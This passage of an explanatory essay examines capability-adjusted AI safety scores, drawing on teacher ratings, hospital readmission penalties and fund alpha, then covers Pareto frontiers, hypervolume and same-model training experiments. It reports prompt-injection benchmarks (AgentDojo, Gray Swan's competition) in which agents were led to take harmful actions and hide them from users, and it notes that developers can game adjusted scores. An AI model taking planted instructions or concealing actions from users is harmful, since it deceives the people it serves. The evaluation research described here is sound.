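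Adjusting without earlier scores was therefore much worse than adjusting for earlier scores and little else. For a fine-tuned language model, the closest equivalent of an earlier score is the base model's result on the same safety test. Most adjusted safety scores instead control for the finished model's capability, which the developer's training may have changed. This is like judging a mathematics teacher after controlling for end-of-year English scores. In elementary schools, where one teacher usually covers both subjects, Chetty and colleagues found that a one-unit improvement in teaching in one subject raised scores in the other by 0.237. Controlling for English scores would remove part of what the teacher had achieved.

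Adjusting for base-model scores would not fully solve the problem, because many developers make both the base model and the finished one, whereas a teacher receives pupils whom someone else taught the year before. If a company removes dangerous material from its pretraining data, it gets no credit for doing so once its score is adjusted for the base model's safety.

A line fitted across all teachers can attribute part of a teacher's effect to the pupils' characteristics, so Chetty and colleagues estimated the slope β by comparing pupils of the same teacher. A similar problem can arise with AI developers. Suppose developer A has models with capabilities of 1 and 2 and safety scores of 50 and 52, and developer B has models with capabilities of 4 and 5 and safety scores of 68 and 70. A line through all four models has a slope of 5.6 and puts B's average residual only 1.2 points above A's. But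 within each developer, safety rises by only two points per point of capability, and adjusting with that slope leaves B 12 points ahead.

In New York, the two methods produced nearly the same ratings (a correlation of 0.98), because most differences between pupils were within classrooms. Developers have far fewer models than teachers have pupils. There may also be no single slope within developers to estimate, because in the audit by Wang and colleagues the relationship between capability and safety was positive at some companies and negative at others.

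### The dispute over teacher ratings

A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what pupils learned in fourth grade. *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (Rothstein, 2008) used this fact to test three common value-added models on data from North Carolina. In the models' estimates, fifth-grade teachers had large "effects" on their pupils' progress in fourth grade. The likely reason is that schools assign pupils to classes partly by past performance, so some teachers get pupils who were already progressing faster.

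Chetty and colleagues found the same sorting in New York but calculated that it barely affected the ratings. Adding pupils' scores from two years earlier would have removed at most 2.6% of bias. This left Rothstein's larger worry that schools also sort pupils by things nobody records. The test with staff changes was meant to settle that question.

In a comment, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Rothstein (2017) repeated the staff-change test in North Carolina and got nearly the same result, with scores rising by 1.03 units per predicted unit. But pupils' scores from the previous year, before the new teachers had taught them, also rose, by 0.144 units. He traced most of this to classrooms that the original analysis had left out. After including them and adjusting for how well prepared the pupils were, he estimated forecast bias at about 15%.

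In a reply also titled *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) argued that Rothstein's way of filling in missing ratings creates its own bias, and that his check on earlier scores would reject valid research designs. The two sides closely agree on the numbers but interpret them differently.

Even a small forecast bias allows large errors about individual teachers. If *b* is the lasting error caused by the kind of pupils a teacher usually gets, and it is unrelated to the teacher's true effect, then

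λ = V(μ) / (V(μ) + V(*b*))

If λ is 0.85, the variance of these errors is about 18% of the variance of true effects. Rothstein estimates that this figure could be nearly 35% if the errors are negatively correlated with the true effects, as another researcher found. A teacher who gets unusually difficult pupils every year will get an unfair rating every year.

Adjusted safety scores have the same kind of lasting error when a developer specialises in a skill that the capability measure does not cover, and a longer safety test will not correct it.

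Rothstein's first test would be easy to copy for open-weight models. An analyst who attributes developers' residuals to their fine-tuning could check whether those residuals also predict the safety of the base models. If they do, the residuals partly reflect differences that existed before fine-tuning.

The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) reports that differences between teachers account for 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores in most studies. Teachers' ratings have large standard errors even with several years of data, and their rankings can change substantially with a different model or test. The association recommended publishing every rating with a measure of its precision, and it still thought averages over many teachers could help compare training programmes. It warned that using ratings to decide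 pay or dismissals might lead teachers to spend more time on test preparation and less on helping colleagues. Most of the evidence supporting the models came from districts where little depended on the scores.

Defenders say critics hold the ratings to an impossible standard. The American Statistical Association (2015) quotes one who argued that the ratings should be compared with other ways of evaluating teachers, all of which make mistakes. This is a fair point about safety scores too, because the unadjusted score is also a poor measure of how much safety work a developer did. An adjusted score could be inaccurate and still improve on it.

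School districts from Washington to Los Angeles nonetheless used the ratings to evaluate teachers. The American Educational Research Association's *AERA Issues Statement on the Use of Value-Added Models* advised against relying on them for high-stakes decisions, and the federal Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 let states decide whether to use test scores in evaluating teachers. The dispute had gone on for years even with millions of test results available, so a panel of 26 related language models is unlikely to settle a similar dispute about AI companies.

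### Hospitals and poor patients

Since October 2012, Medicare has reduced payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. For each of several conditions, such as heart failure and pneumonia, it calculates

excess readmission ratio = predicted readmissions / expected readmissions

Both figures adjust for the patients' age and illnesses. The predicted figure includes an estimate of the hospital's own effect, and the expected figure is for an average hospital treating the same patients. A ratio of predicted to expected above 1 means the hospital does worse than average. This ratio is a residual calculated by division instead of subtraction, and a high one can cost a hospital up to 3% of its basic Medicare payments.

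The best evidence that the ratio reflects care comes from *Hospital-Readmission Risk* (Krumholz et al., 2017), which compared the same patients' stays at different hospitals for similar conditions. Readmission was 2 percentage points more likely after a stay in the worst-rated quarter of hospitals than after one in the best-rated quarter. Hospitals with closer ratings showed no clear difference. The AI equivalent would be to apply two developers' safety training to the same base model.

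The ratio does not adjust for poverty, although patients without money, transport or help at home may return to hospital more often regardless of how good their care was. This omission penalises hospitals for the patients they serve, but adjusting for poverty may set a lower standard of care for poor patients.

Suppose one in five patients is poor at hospital A and four in five at hospital B. At A, 15% of better-off patients and 17% of poor patients return. At B, 18% and 20% do. The overall rates are 15.4% and 19.6%, a gap of 4.2 points. Within each hospital, the rate for poor patients is only 2 points higher, so the different mix of patients explains 1.2 points of the gap. The other 3 points affect both groups at B and may reflect worse care. An adjustment that compared only the hospitals' overall rates with their shares of poor patients would attribute all 4.2 points to poverty.

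Congress chose a compromise in 2016. Since fiscal year 2019, Medicare has sorted hospitals into five groups by the share of their patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the insurance programme for people with low incomes. It compares each hospital's readmission ratio with the median of its group. The ratio itself is not adjusted for poverty, so the public can still see which hospitals have more readmissions than expected.

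Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019) found that this change moved penalties away from hospitals with the most poor patients and towards those with the fewest. But *Accounting For Patients' Socioeconomic Status Does Not Change Hospital Readmission Rates* (Bernheim and colleagues, 2016) found that adding patients' economic status to the prediction equation made almost no difference to hospitals' results. One likely explanation is that the equation mostly removes differences between patients, like the 1.2 points in the example. Comparing hospitals only within groups removes any difference between the groups, whether it comes from poverty or from care.

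Safety evaluators could likewise publish unadjusted scores and compare each model with others of similar capability. This avoids fitting a line, but if every small model is unsafe, the median small model will still look acceptable. The fairness argument is also weaker for AI, because a developer decides how capable a model to build and whether to release it, whereas a hospital in a poor district cannot choose its patients.

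Hospitals and AI developers can both improve their adjusted scores by manipulating the adjustment. A hospital that records more illnesses makes its patients look sicker, which raises the number of readmissions Medicare expects. A developer could raise its adjusted safety score by submitting capability results from a weaker setting.

Penalties based on one outcome may also worsen another. Wadhera and colleagues (2018) found that deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital rose among patients with heart failure or pneumonia after the readmission programme was introduced. Researchers still dispute whether the penalties contributed, since deaths among heart failure patients had already been rising. A regulator who penalised low adjusted scores on one safety test would likewise need to monitor results on the others.

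### Fund managers and the choice of benchmark

A fund can earn high returns simply by taking more risk in a rising market. Jensen (1967), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, therefore measured the return that remains after accounting for market risk, now known as Jensen's alpha. In the notation of McGraw Hill's *Measuring fund performance*, it comes from the regression

*r*p − *r*f = α + β(*r*m − *r*f)

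where *r*p is the fund's return, *r*f is the return on a safe investment and *r*m is the return on the market. β measures how strongly the fund moves with the market. If the safe return is 2%, the market returns 8% and β is 1.2, the predicted return is 2 + 1.2 × 6, or 9.2%. A fund that earned 10% has an alpha of 0.8 points.

Jensen applied the measure to 115 funds and found that, on average, they had not beaten buying and holding the market. He also found little evidence that any single fund had done better than expected by chance. His study began a large literature that made many investors doubt whether active managers were worth their fees. In the United States, index funds' share of equity fund assets rose from less than 8% in 1997 to over 40% in 2017.

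Alpha depends on which index is used to represent the market. If a second index returned 9% and the fund's β against it was also 1.2, the predicted return would be 10.4% and the fund's alpha would be −0.4 points. Roll (1977), in *A Critique of the Asset Pricing Theory's Tests*, showed that choosing between imperfect indices does not solve this problem.

His argument concerns efficient portfolios, meaning those for which no other portfolio had a higher return at the same variance. For any such portfolio *m*, the average return of every asset or fund *j* satisfies exactly

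*r*j = *r*z + βj(*r*m − *r*z)

where *z* is a portfolio whose returns had no correlation with those of *m*. This follows from the mathematics alone and holds for any set of past returns, whatever produced them. With *r*z in place of the safe return, the right-hand side is the return that Jensen's method predicts. Every fund then has an alpha of zero before expenses, however well or badly its manager chose investments. Alphas can differ from zero only if the benchmark is inefficient, and Roll asked what would then justify using it as a benchmark.

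The true market would include every asset, even people's future earnings, so nobody can observe it. Analysts use a share index instead and are reassured that reasonable indices move closely together. Roll found this unconvincing. One well-known study had rejected the theory, yet in the same data, an efficient portfolio that would have supported it perfectly had a correlation of 0.895 with the index the researchers used.

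General ability is just as hard to observe directly. The correlation of 0.934 between Chatbot Arena ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index is only slightly higher than the one in Roll's example, so it does not make the two interchangeable as covariates.

An analyst can also make differences in safety disappear by fitting the baseline too closely. A regression that covers 13 models and uses 12 capability tests as separate covariates has 13 adjustable numbers, including the intercept. It will normally fit every model's safety score exactly, leaving residuals of zero, even if the developers' safety work differed greatly. Using a single composite capability score avoids this, provided the analyst does not choose its weights to predict safety.

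Finance has two advantages over AI evaluation. A fund reports returns every month, so an analyst can estimate its β from its own history. A language model usually has only one capability score and one safety score, so evaluators predict its safety from other companies' models. Investors whose manager has a negative alpha can also switch to an index fund that tracks the benchmark and has about the same market risk. A company choosing a language model cannot deploy a point on a fitted line, so its most useful baseline is another model it could use.

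## Plotting safety against capability

A plot with capability on one axis and safety on the other lets readers compare each model with other real models instead of with a regression's prediction. It also shows the original safety scores.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Model A dominates model B if A scores at least as high on both safety and capability and higher on at least one of them. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model dominates. To find it:

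1. Sort the models by capability, highest first. If two are tied, put the safer one first.
2. Put the first model on the frontier.
3. Go down the list and add each model that is safer than every model above it. A model that ties with a frontier model on both scores also belongs there.

The table applies these steps to the six invented models used earlier to illustrate residuals.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Dominated by | Rank by residual |
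|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 62 | 4, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 58 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 76 | none | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 70 | none | 6 |

Among the first five models, model 5 is both the safest and the most capable, so it is the only one on the frontier. Model 6 is more capable than model 5 but less safe, so neither dominates the other, and the frontier for all six models consists of these two.

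Model 4 has the best residual, although model 5 beats it on both scores. Model 6 has the worst residual but is on the frontier because no other model is as capable. A company using only these two scores would have no reason to choose model 4. It might choose model 6 if it decided that the extra capability was worth six points of safety, which can't be read off the plot.

Dominance depends only on the order of the scores, so converting them to logits or ranks does not change the frontier. Adding a model to the panel can push others off the frontier, but it cannot move a dominated model onto it. By contrast, adding model 6 raised model 5's residual by five points.

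The plot is much less useful for showing who did safety work. If safety rises steadily with capability, the most capable model dominates all the others. In the earlier example where safety rose from 48 to 80 in step with capability, only the fifth model is on the frontier, whether capability or safety work produced the rise. The upward trend in *LPS-Bench* is ambiguous in the same way.

Differences between models of similar capability are more informative. For example, Wang and colleagues found a wide gap in misalignment safety between o3-mini and DeepSeek V3 in their audit.

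### Trade-off plots from 2022 to 2024

Early plots of this kind often used helpfulness in place of general capability. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to compare replies from different models, then turned the choices into separate Elo ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained for both.

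Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted strongly in the preference models, which learn to predict which reply people will choose. A preference model trained on only one of these goals did worse than chance on the other. The conflict was weaker in larger models. When Bai and colleagues increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models may be better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, in which case greater capability makes the trade-off less severe.

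Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) plotted the same two ratings at successive points in training. In its new method, a model criticised and revised its own replies according to written principles, and was then trained using an AI's judgements of harmlessness instead of people's. The resulting models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human feedback.

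The crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Bai and colleagues say this is why the two kinds of model trained on human feedback did not differ more in harmlessness. The safety axis therefore partly measured what most people would call helpfulness.

MACHIAVELLI (2023) scores both how well an agent plays its text adventure games and how much harm the agent does, so researchers can plot reward against ethical behaviour. Ren and colleagues cite the benchmark when presenting the argument that machine ethics needs a better trade-off between ethical behaviour and the competitive behaviour that the market demands.

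In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) plotted how many office tasks an agent completed against its resistance to instructions planted in emails, web pages and other data. They measured resistance by the share of cases in which the attacker achieved their goal and, separately, by the share in which the agent still did the user's task correctly under attack. For each measure, the table shows in bold the models on the frontier between that measure and the tasks solved without an attack.

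| Model | Tasks solved, no attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | **33.9%** | **51.2%** |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 47.7% | 50.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | **11.3%** | **52.5%** |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 28.6% | **54.1%** |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 26.7% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 25.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.1% | 12.2% | 34.2% |
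| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 20.0% | 18.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | **8.4%** | 34.7% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | **1.0%** | 25.1% |

By the first measure, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when they follow the planted instruction. This probably helps explain why Command R+ and GPT-3.5 Turbo are on that frontier. Both drop off it under the second measure, which requires the agent to do something right, and resistance then rises strongly with capability. The two measures therefore lead to opposite conclusions about capability and safety, even though the models and tests are the same.

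### Plots from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use AgentDojo's two measures, attack success and task completion. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, reports both for agents with a separate model that checks each action before it happens. Recent plots of safety against more general measures of capability show no consistent trend.

For biological risks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) plots safety scores against general and biological capability. The most capable models often had lower safety scores, and models that reason at length before answering were inconsistent. A second plot replaces general capability with hazardous capability, such as knowledge useful for biological attacks. The usual definition of dominance does not suit that plot, because a higher hazardous capability score is not clearly better.

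Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to planted instructions. Gray Swan ran the study as a public competition, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply.

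Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also highly capable. Most models ran with extended reasoning off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others ran with it on. Capability scores measured with reasoning on would place the models that ran with it off too far along the capability axis.

All fifteen models in *HEARSAYBENCH* have fairly low safety scores. None averaged above 3.08 on harm avoidance, although the best scored 4.41 for comprehension and 4.76 for tone. Publishing only residuals would hide this weakness. On capability and harm avoidance, GPT-6.1 Sol dominates Kimi K2.6, but neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 dominates the other.

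*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) compares training methods by plotting safety against helpfulness. Plaut trained four open-weight models on safety, on helpfulness, on the two in sequence, and on both together. The models were tested on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, in which another model scores the agent separately for safety and helpfulness. The results lay close to a single falling line (*R*² = 0.77), so methods that made agents safer also made them less helpful. Training on both goals at once gave results on the same line, so it did not avoid the trade-off.

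The training data included models that scored high on both safety and helpfulness. An agent could often do so by gathering information and then offering the user clear options before acting. In individual runs from that data, the two scores were almost unrelated (*R*² = 0.01), so the trade-off seems to come from how training changed the models rather than from a built-in conflict between the scores.

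### Measurement error near the frontier

Very small differences can decide which models are on the frontier. In AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 71 of 629 cases against Claude 3 Opus and in 77 against Gemini 1.5 Flash. Seven fewer successes against Flash would have put it on the frontier. On the other measure of resistance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo are within three points of each other, and each has a 95% margin of error of about 3.9 points. If their true scores are equal, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet belongs on that frontier.

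Even these margins are probably too narrow. The published margin for the share of tasks that Claude 3 Opus solved without an attack is ±3.7 points, which is what 629 independent tests would give. But AgentDojo has only 97 different user tasks, and 97 independent tests would give about ±9.4 points.

Random error also creates frontiers where no real differences exist. Suppose ten models are equally safe and equally capable, and their scores differ only because of independent errors on each axis. Sorted by measured capability, the *k*th model is on the frontier if it has the highest safety score of the first *k*, which has a probability of 1/*k*. The expected number on the frontier is

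1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.9

These models will also appear to show a trade-off between safety and capability, but the downward slope of their frontier is not evidence of one, because any frontier with more than one distinct point slopes downwards.

An analyst can use a bootstrap to estimate how often a model would be on the frontier. For AgentDojo, this means resampling whole user tasks, since cases that share a task are related. Error bars on both axes are a simpler option, although Bai and colleagues left them out of their main plot to make it easier to read.

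### Choosing the axes

The safest model on a given test is always on the frontier, unless it ties with a more capable one. *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models on several kinds of severe risk, and eight of them had the best score in at least one column of its results. GLM-4.5-Air had the best score in one category despite being last overall, and Kimi K2 Thinking, the best model overall, was worst on manipulation. Barring ties, an evaluator could put any of those eight models on the frontier by choosing the right safety test.

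When a safety test is too easy, many models can tie for the top score, and capability then decides a comparison that was supposed to be about safety. On one set of forbidden requests in the audit by Wang and colleagues, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so only the most capable of the 11 can be on the frontier.

The two axes can also partly measure the same thing. ToolEmu's original instructions for scoring helpfulness largely asked whether the agent had completed the task safely. Plaut removed every reference to safety from these instructions before making the plot. With the original instructions, an unsafe agent would have lost points on both axes, which could have hidden part of the trade-off.

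Evaluators can use more than two axes. *MoMHa* (2026) compares ways of setting up the software around a model on accuracy, safety and the number of tokens used. It plots each of 17 domains separately, because the combined plot doesn't show where each method does badly. But the more axes there are, the less likely one model is to dominate another. Among ten equal models with random scores, a third axis raises the expected number on the frontier from 2.9 to 5.1, so the frontier rules out fewer choices.

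### Hypervolume

Hypervolume summarises a whole frontier in one number. With two axes, it is the area that the frontier models dominate, measured from a reference point that represents poor results on both. For frontier models in order of increasing capability C, with safety scores S, it is

hypervolume = Σ (C*ᵢ* − C*ᵢ*₋₁)(S*ᵢ* − *s*₀)

where *s*₀ is the safety score of the reference point and C₀ is its capability.

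With a reference point of zero on both axes, the first five invented models have a hypervolume of 5 × 76, or 380. Model 6 adds 1 × 70, which raises the total by 18% to 450, even though model 6 is less safe than model 5. A developer could present a rise in hypervolume as progress on safety when only capability had improved.

The reference point also affects how much credit each model gets. Without model 5, the frontier would consist of models 4 and 6, and the hypervolume would be 4 × 74 + 2 × 70 = 436. Model 5 adds 14 and model 6 adds 70. If the reference safety score is 60 instead of zero, model 5 still adds 14 but model 6 adds only 10, which reverses their order. Rescaling an axis, such as by using logits, can also change the relative contributions, even though it leaves the frontier unchanged.

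## Comparing versions of the same model

Regressions and trade-off plots mostly compare models that differ in size, training data, developer and release date. Researchers who can train models can avoid these confounders by making versions of one model that differ only in the step they want to study, as Meta did with its six variants of Llama 2.

### One base model, one change

The simplest experiment needs two versions, one trained with the safety method and one without. Researchers run the same tests on both and calculate

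effect on safety = safety score with the method − safety score without it

Researchers calculate the effect on capability in the same way. Both versions come from the same base model, so a bigger budget or better pretraining data can't explain the difference between them. Researchers can therefore measure the effect directly instead of using a regression to estimate it from other companies' models.

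Comparing a company's old and new products provides much weaker evidence, because many things change between releases. Anthropic found several alignment problems in its Claude 4 models during training, including greater susceptibility to jailbreaks. It says the causes were unclear at first, as was which fixes would work outside the scenarios it had tested. It later changed its safety training methods, data and rewards, and reports substantially better alignment since Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing Claude 4 with Opus 4.5 can't show how much each change contributed.

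In another project, Anthropic started from a single early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. It asked Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, to fix the early version's alignment failures. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best one brought alignment scores close to those of Anthropic's production models. Every attempt started from the same model, so it is reasonable to credit the improvement to the added training. But if the published score comes from the same tests used to choose the best attempt, it will be somewhat too high, because luck partly determines which attempt scores best.

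Small effects also need repeated testing. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the same saved versions of a small reasoning model twice with the same recorded settings. A version with extra safety training gave unsafe replies 3.0 points more often than the original in one test and 5.5 points less often in the other.

A result from one base model may not apply to another, even one of the same size. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method of training on preferences with a version that trains in stages. The staged version reduced harmful responses by 35.3 points on Qwen3 8B but by only 6.6 points on Llama 3 8B.

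### Crossing size with training

Researchers can find out whether a method's effect depends on scale by training models of several sizes both with and without it. This is a crossed design. It gives the effect of the method at each size and the effect of size with and without the method. The interaction is the difference between the method's effects:

interaction = effect of the method on the large model − effect on the small model

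*StepSafe* (2026) compares two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without training to recognise when to intervene in an agent's actions. Its main score, J, is twice the percentage accuracy, minus 100, apart from rounding, so a model that was right half the time would score zero.

| Measure | 4B, untrained | 4B, trained | 8B, untrained | 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J (higher is better) | 28.5 | 53.0 | 35.9 | 54.4 |
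| Attacks that succeeded | 33.3% | 27.6% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Usefulness | 64.1 | 80.0 | 63.6 | 74.8 |

Training raised J by 24.5 points in the 4B model and 18.5 in the 8B model, while doubling the size of the untrained model raised it by 7.4. Size had a larger effect on attack success. Training reduced it by 5.7 points at 4B and 1.0 at 8B, while doubling the size reduced it by 10.6 points without training and 5.9 with it. *StepSafe* therefore supports the claim that training matters more than scale when the measure is J, but contradicts it when the measure is attack success. The 1.0-point reduction at 8B may be noise, since attack success at 4B varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

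Methods can also differ in whether their advantage grows or shrinks with model size. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, the advantage of training in stages grew with size across three Qwen3 models.

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared three sizes of Qwen3 with and without an additional training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the base model learns from explanations it wrote for harmful requests and ordinary tasks such as mathematics problems. The table gives averages over seven safety and seven general benchmarks, leaving out four that shared sources with the training data.

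| Size | Attacks that succeeded, without → with the stage | General ability, without → with the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 30.4% → 8.4% | 29.8 → 58.6 |
| 4B | 34.1% → 6.6% | 47.6 → 73.1 |
| 8B | 25.4% → 4.9% | 70.3 → 77.1 |

The added training stage lowered attack success by 20 to 28 points at every model size. Without that stage, going from 1.7B to 8B parameters lowered attack success by only 5 points. The 1.7B model with the added stage was also far safer than the 8B model without it, although its general ability was lower.

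General ability rose as well, probably in part because base models have little practice at answering questions before this training. But the safety gain seems to depend on the safety examples rather than on the rise in ability. When Zhao and colleagues trained a third version of the 4B model on the same amount of data but left out harmful requests, attack success stayed high. When they used only harmful requests, attack success fell to zero, but the model refused many more harmless requests and became less capable. Their default mix, with a quarter harmful requests, gave the best balance.

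They also varied the later fine-tuning data. Leaving out all safety examples raised attack success at 1.7B by 9.1 points without the added stage and by 2.3 points with it. At 4B, the increases were 2.8 and 2.1 points. At 8B, attack success fell by 1.0 point without the stage and rose by 1.7 points with it. Models that had gone through the stage were safer in every case, but they lost clearly less safety only at 1.7B. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, gave stronger evidence that the stage limits this loss. Removing safety prompts and rewards lowered the 4B model's safety by 13.2 points without the stage and by 1.4 points with it.

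### Fine-tuning for ordinary tasks

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe when the data contain nothing harmful. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Krishnapriya Vishnubhotla and three colleagues at Canada's National Research Council investigated this with four small chat models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Qwen. They fine-tuned each model on five sets of harmless data:

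- Alpaca, a collection of general instructions
- GSM8K, school mathematics problems
- Science10k, science questions with reasoning
- ARC, multiple-choice science questions
- BoolQ, yes/no questions about a passage

The researchers used LoRA, a method that takes little compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They tried four LoRA settings for each combination of model and dataset, for a total of 80 training runs. Each run made five passes through the data (epochs), and they tested the model after each one.

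The safety test had 1,840 harmful prompts from four sets. Meta's Llama Guard 3 classified each reply as harmful or not, and a second judge, released with the SORRY-Bench benchmark, classified whether the model had complied with the request. The researchers also measured accuracy on the fine-tuning task and perplexity, which is how improbable a reply is according to another language model. High perplexity often means the text is incoherent.

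Harmful replies generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common. By the end, both 8B models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen 4B, which had started with a high rate of 27%, was safer. Only Llama 1B became less safe on average. A researcher could easily have reached a different conclusion after one epoch than after five. Accuracy was usually highest after the last epoch, so practitioners would probably use that version.

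*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found no such recovery. Attack success against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 epochs of fine-tuning on harmful data. It also kept rising, though less, with mathematics and code data, so the Canadian researchers' use of only harmless data may not explain the difference. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the effect on safety varies with the number of epochs, the dataset and the base model, so both results may hold in their own settings.

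### When lost ability looks like lost safety

Fine-tuning on ARC raised Qwen 4B's accuracy on science questions from 78.2% to 86.9%, while its rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. These results may not show a trade-off between capability and safety, because models fine-tuned on ARC had learned to answer with a single letter and often did so even when the prompt was a harmful request. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that these ratings reflected a lack of capability rather than a lack of safety, and they recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety.

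Inability can also look like safety, as on AgentHarm. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight agents that operate a phone. General ability correlated at 0.906 with taking any relevant action at a risky moment, but at only 0.239 with choosing the safe action once an agent had acted. If an evaluator counts every failure to act as safe, weak agents will look safe.

Missing answers cause the same problem. In the study by Latif and colleagues, the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts on one benchmark, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower its unsafe rate to 11.7%.

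The choice of benchmark and judge also changed the Canadian results. Llama 8B fine-tuned on GSM8K was clearly safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts. Llama 1B gave harmful replies less often after the last epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca than after the first, although it complied with more requests overall. Desai and colleagues found a related problem across many models. Assuming a separate underlying trait for each benchmark predicted answers to safety questions better than assuming one trait shared by all benchmarks with the same label. Comparing versions of the same model therefore doesn't establish what a safety test measures.

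### SafeLoRA

SafeLoRA is a method meant to keep a model safe during fine-tuning. It compares the parameters of the base model with those of the safety-trained chat model and treats the difference as the direction of safety. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, it adjusts changes that depart too far from this direction. The method requires no extra data or training.

The table compares the most accurate version from each method for six of the 16 combinations of model and task.

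| Model and task | LoRA accuracy | LoRA harmful replies | SafeLoRA accuracy | SafeLoRA harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Science10k | 55.4% | 10.8% | 47.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 8B, Science10k | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | 72.8% | 8.5% | 79.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen 4B, ARC | 86.9% | 48.7% | 85.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 8B, Science10k | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

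Of the 16 combinations, SafeLoRA reduced harmful replies in ten, increased them in four and made almost no difference in two. It lowered accuracy in 11 of the 16. It improved both safety and accuracy for Qwen 4B on GSM8K, and worsened both for Qwen 8B on Science10k. Much of the large improvement for Qwen 4B on ARC may come from restoring coherent answers, which Llama Guard could judge properly.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also report results for the SafeLoRA version with the fewest harmful replies. For Llama 8B on GSM8K, this version had a harmful rate of 2.5%, but its accuracy was 49.7%, only 3.8 points above the model's 45.9% before fine-tuning. The safety score alone would not show that SafeLoRA had removed most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

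### Testing a regression against an experiment

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of their method directly, so we can compare that effect with the results of a regression across their six models. The calculations below are illustrative and do not come from their paper. Safety is 100 minus the attack success rate, and the general benchmarks measure capability. Across the six models, safety and capability have a Pearson correlation of 0.72, and the fitted line has a slope of 0.52.

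| Size | Measured safety gain | Gain after adjustment, line through all six models | Gain after adjustment, line through the three untrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 22.0 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| 4B | 27.5 | 14.1 | 24.1 |
| 8B | 20.5 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

Adjusting with the line fitted to all six models removes almost half of the average safety gain, because the trained models are both safer and more capable. The line fitted to only the untrained models has a slope of just 0.14 and removes far less, but analysts rarely have enough untrained models to fit such a line. Neither adjustment shows how much of the gain occurred because training made the models more capable, and the version trained without harmful requests is better evidence of that.

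A regression can also get the direction of an effect wrong if different ways of making a model more capable affect safety differently. Qwen3 has a "thinking" mode that users can switch on or off without changing the model's parameters. With thinking on, the model reasons at length before answering, which generally helps with hard problems. Latif and colleagues measured how often the model's final answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

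| Size | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

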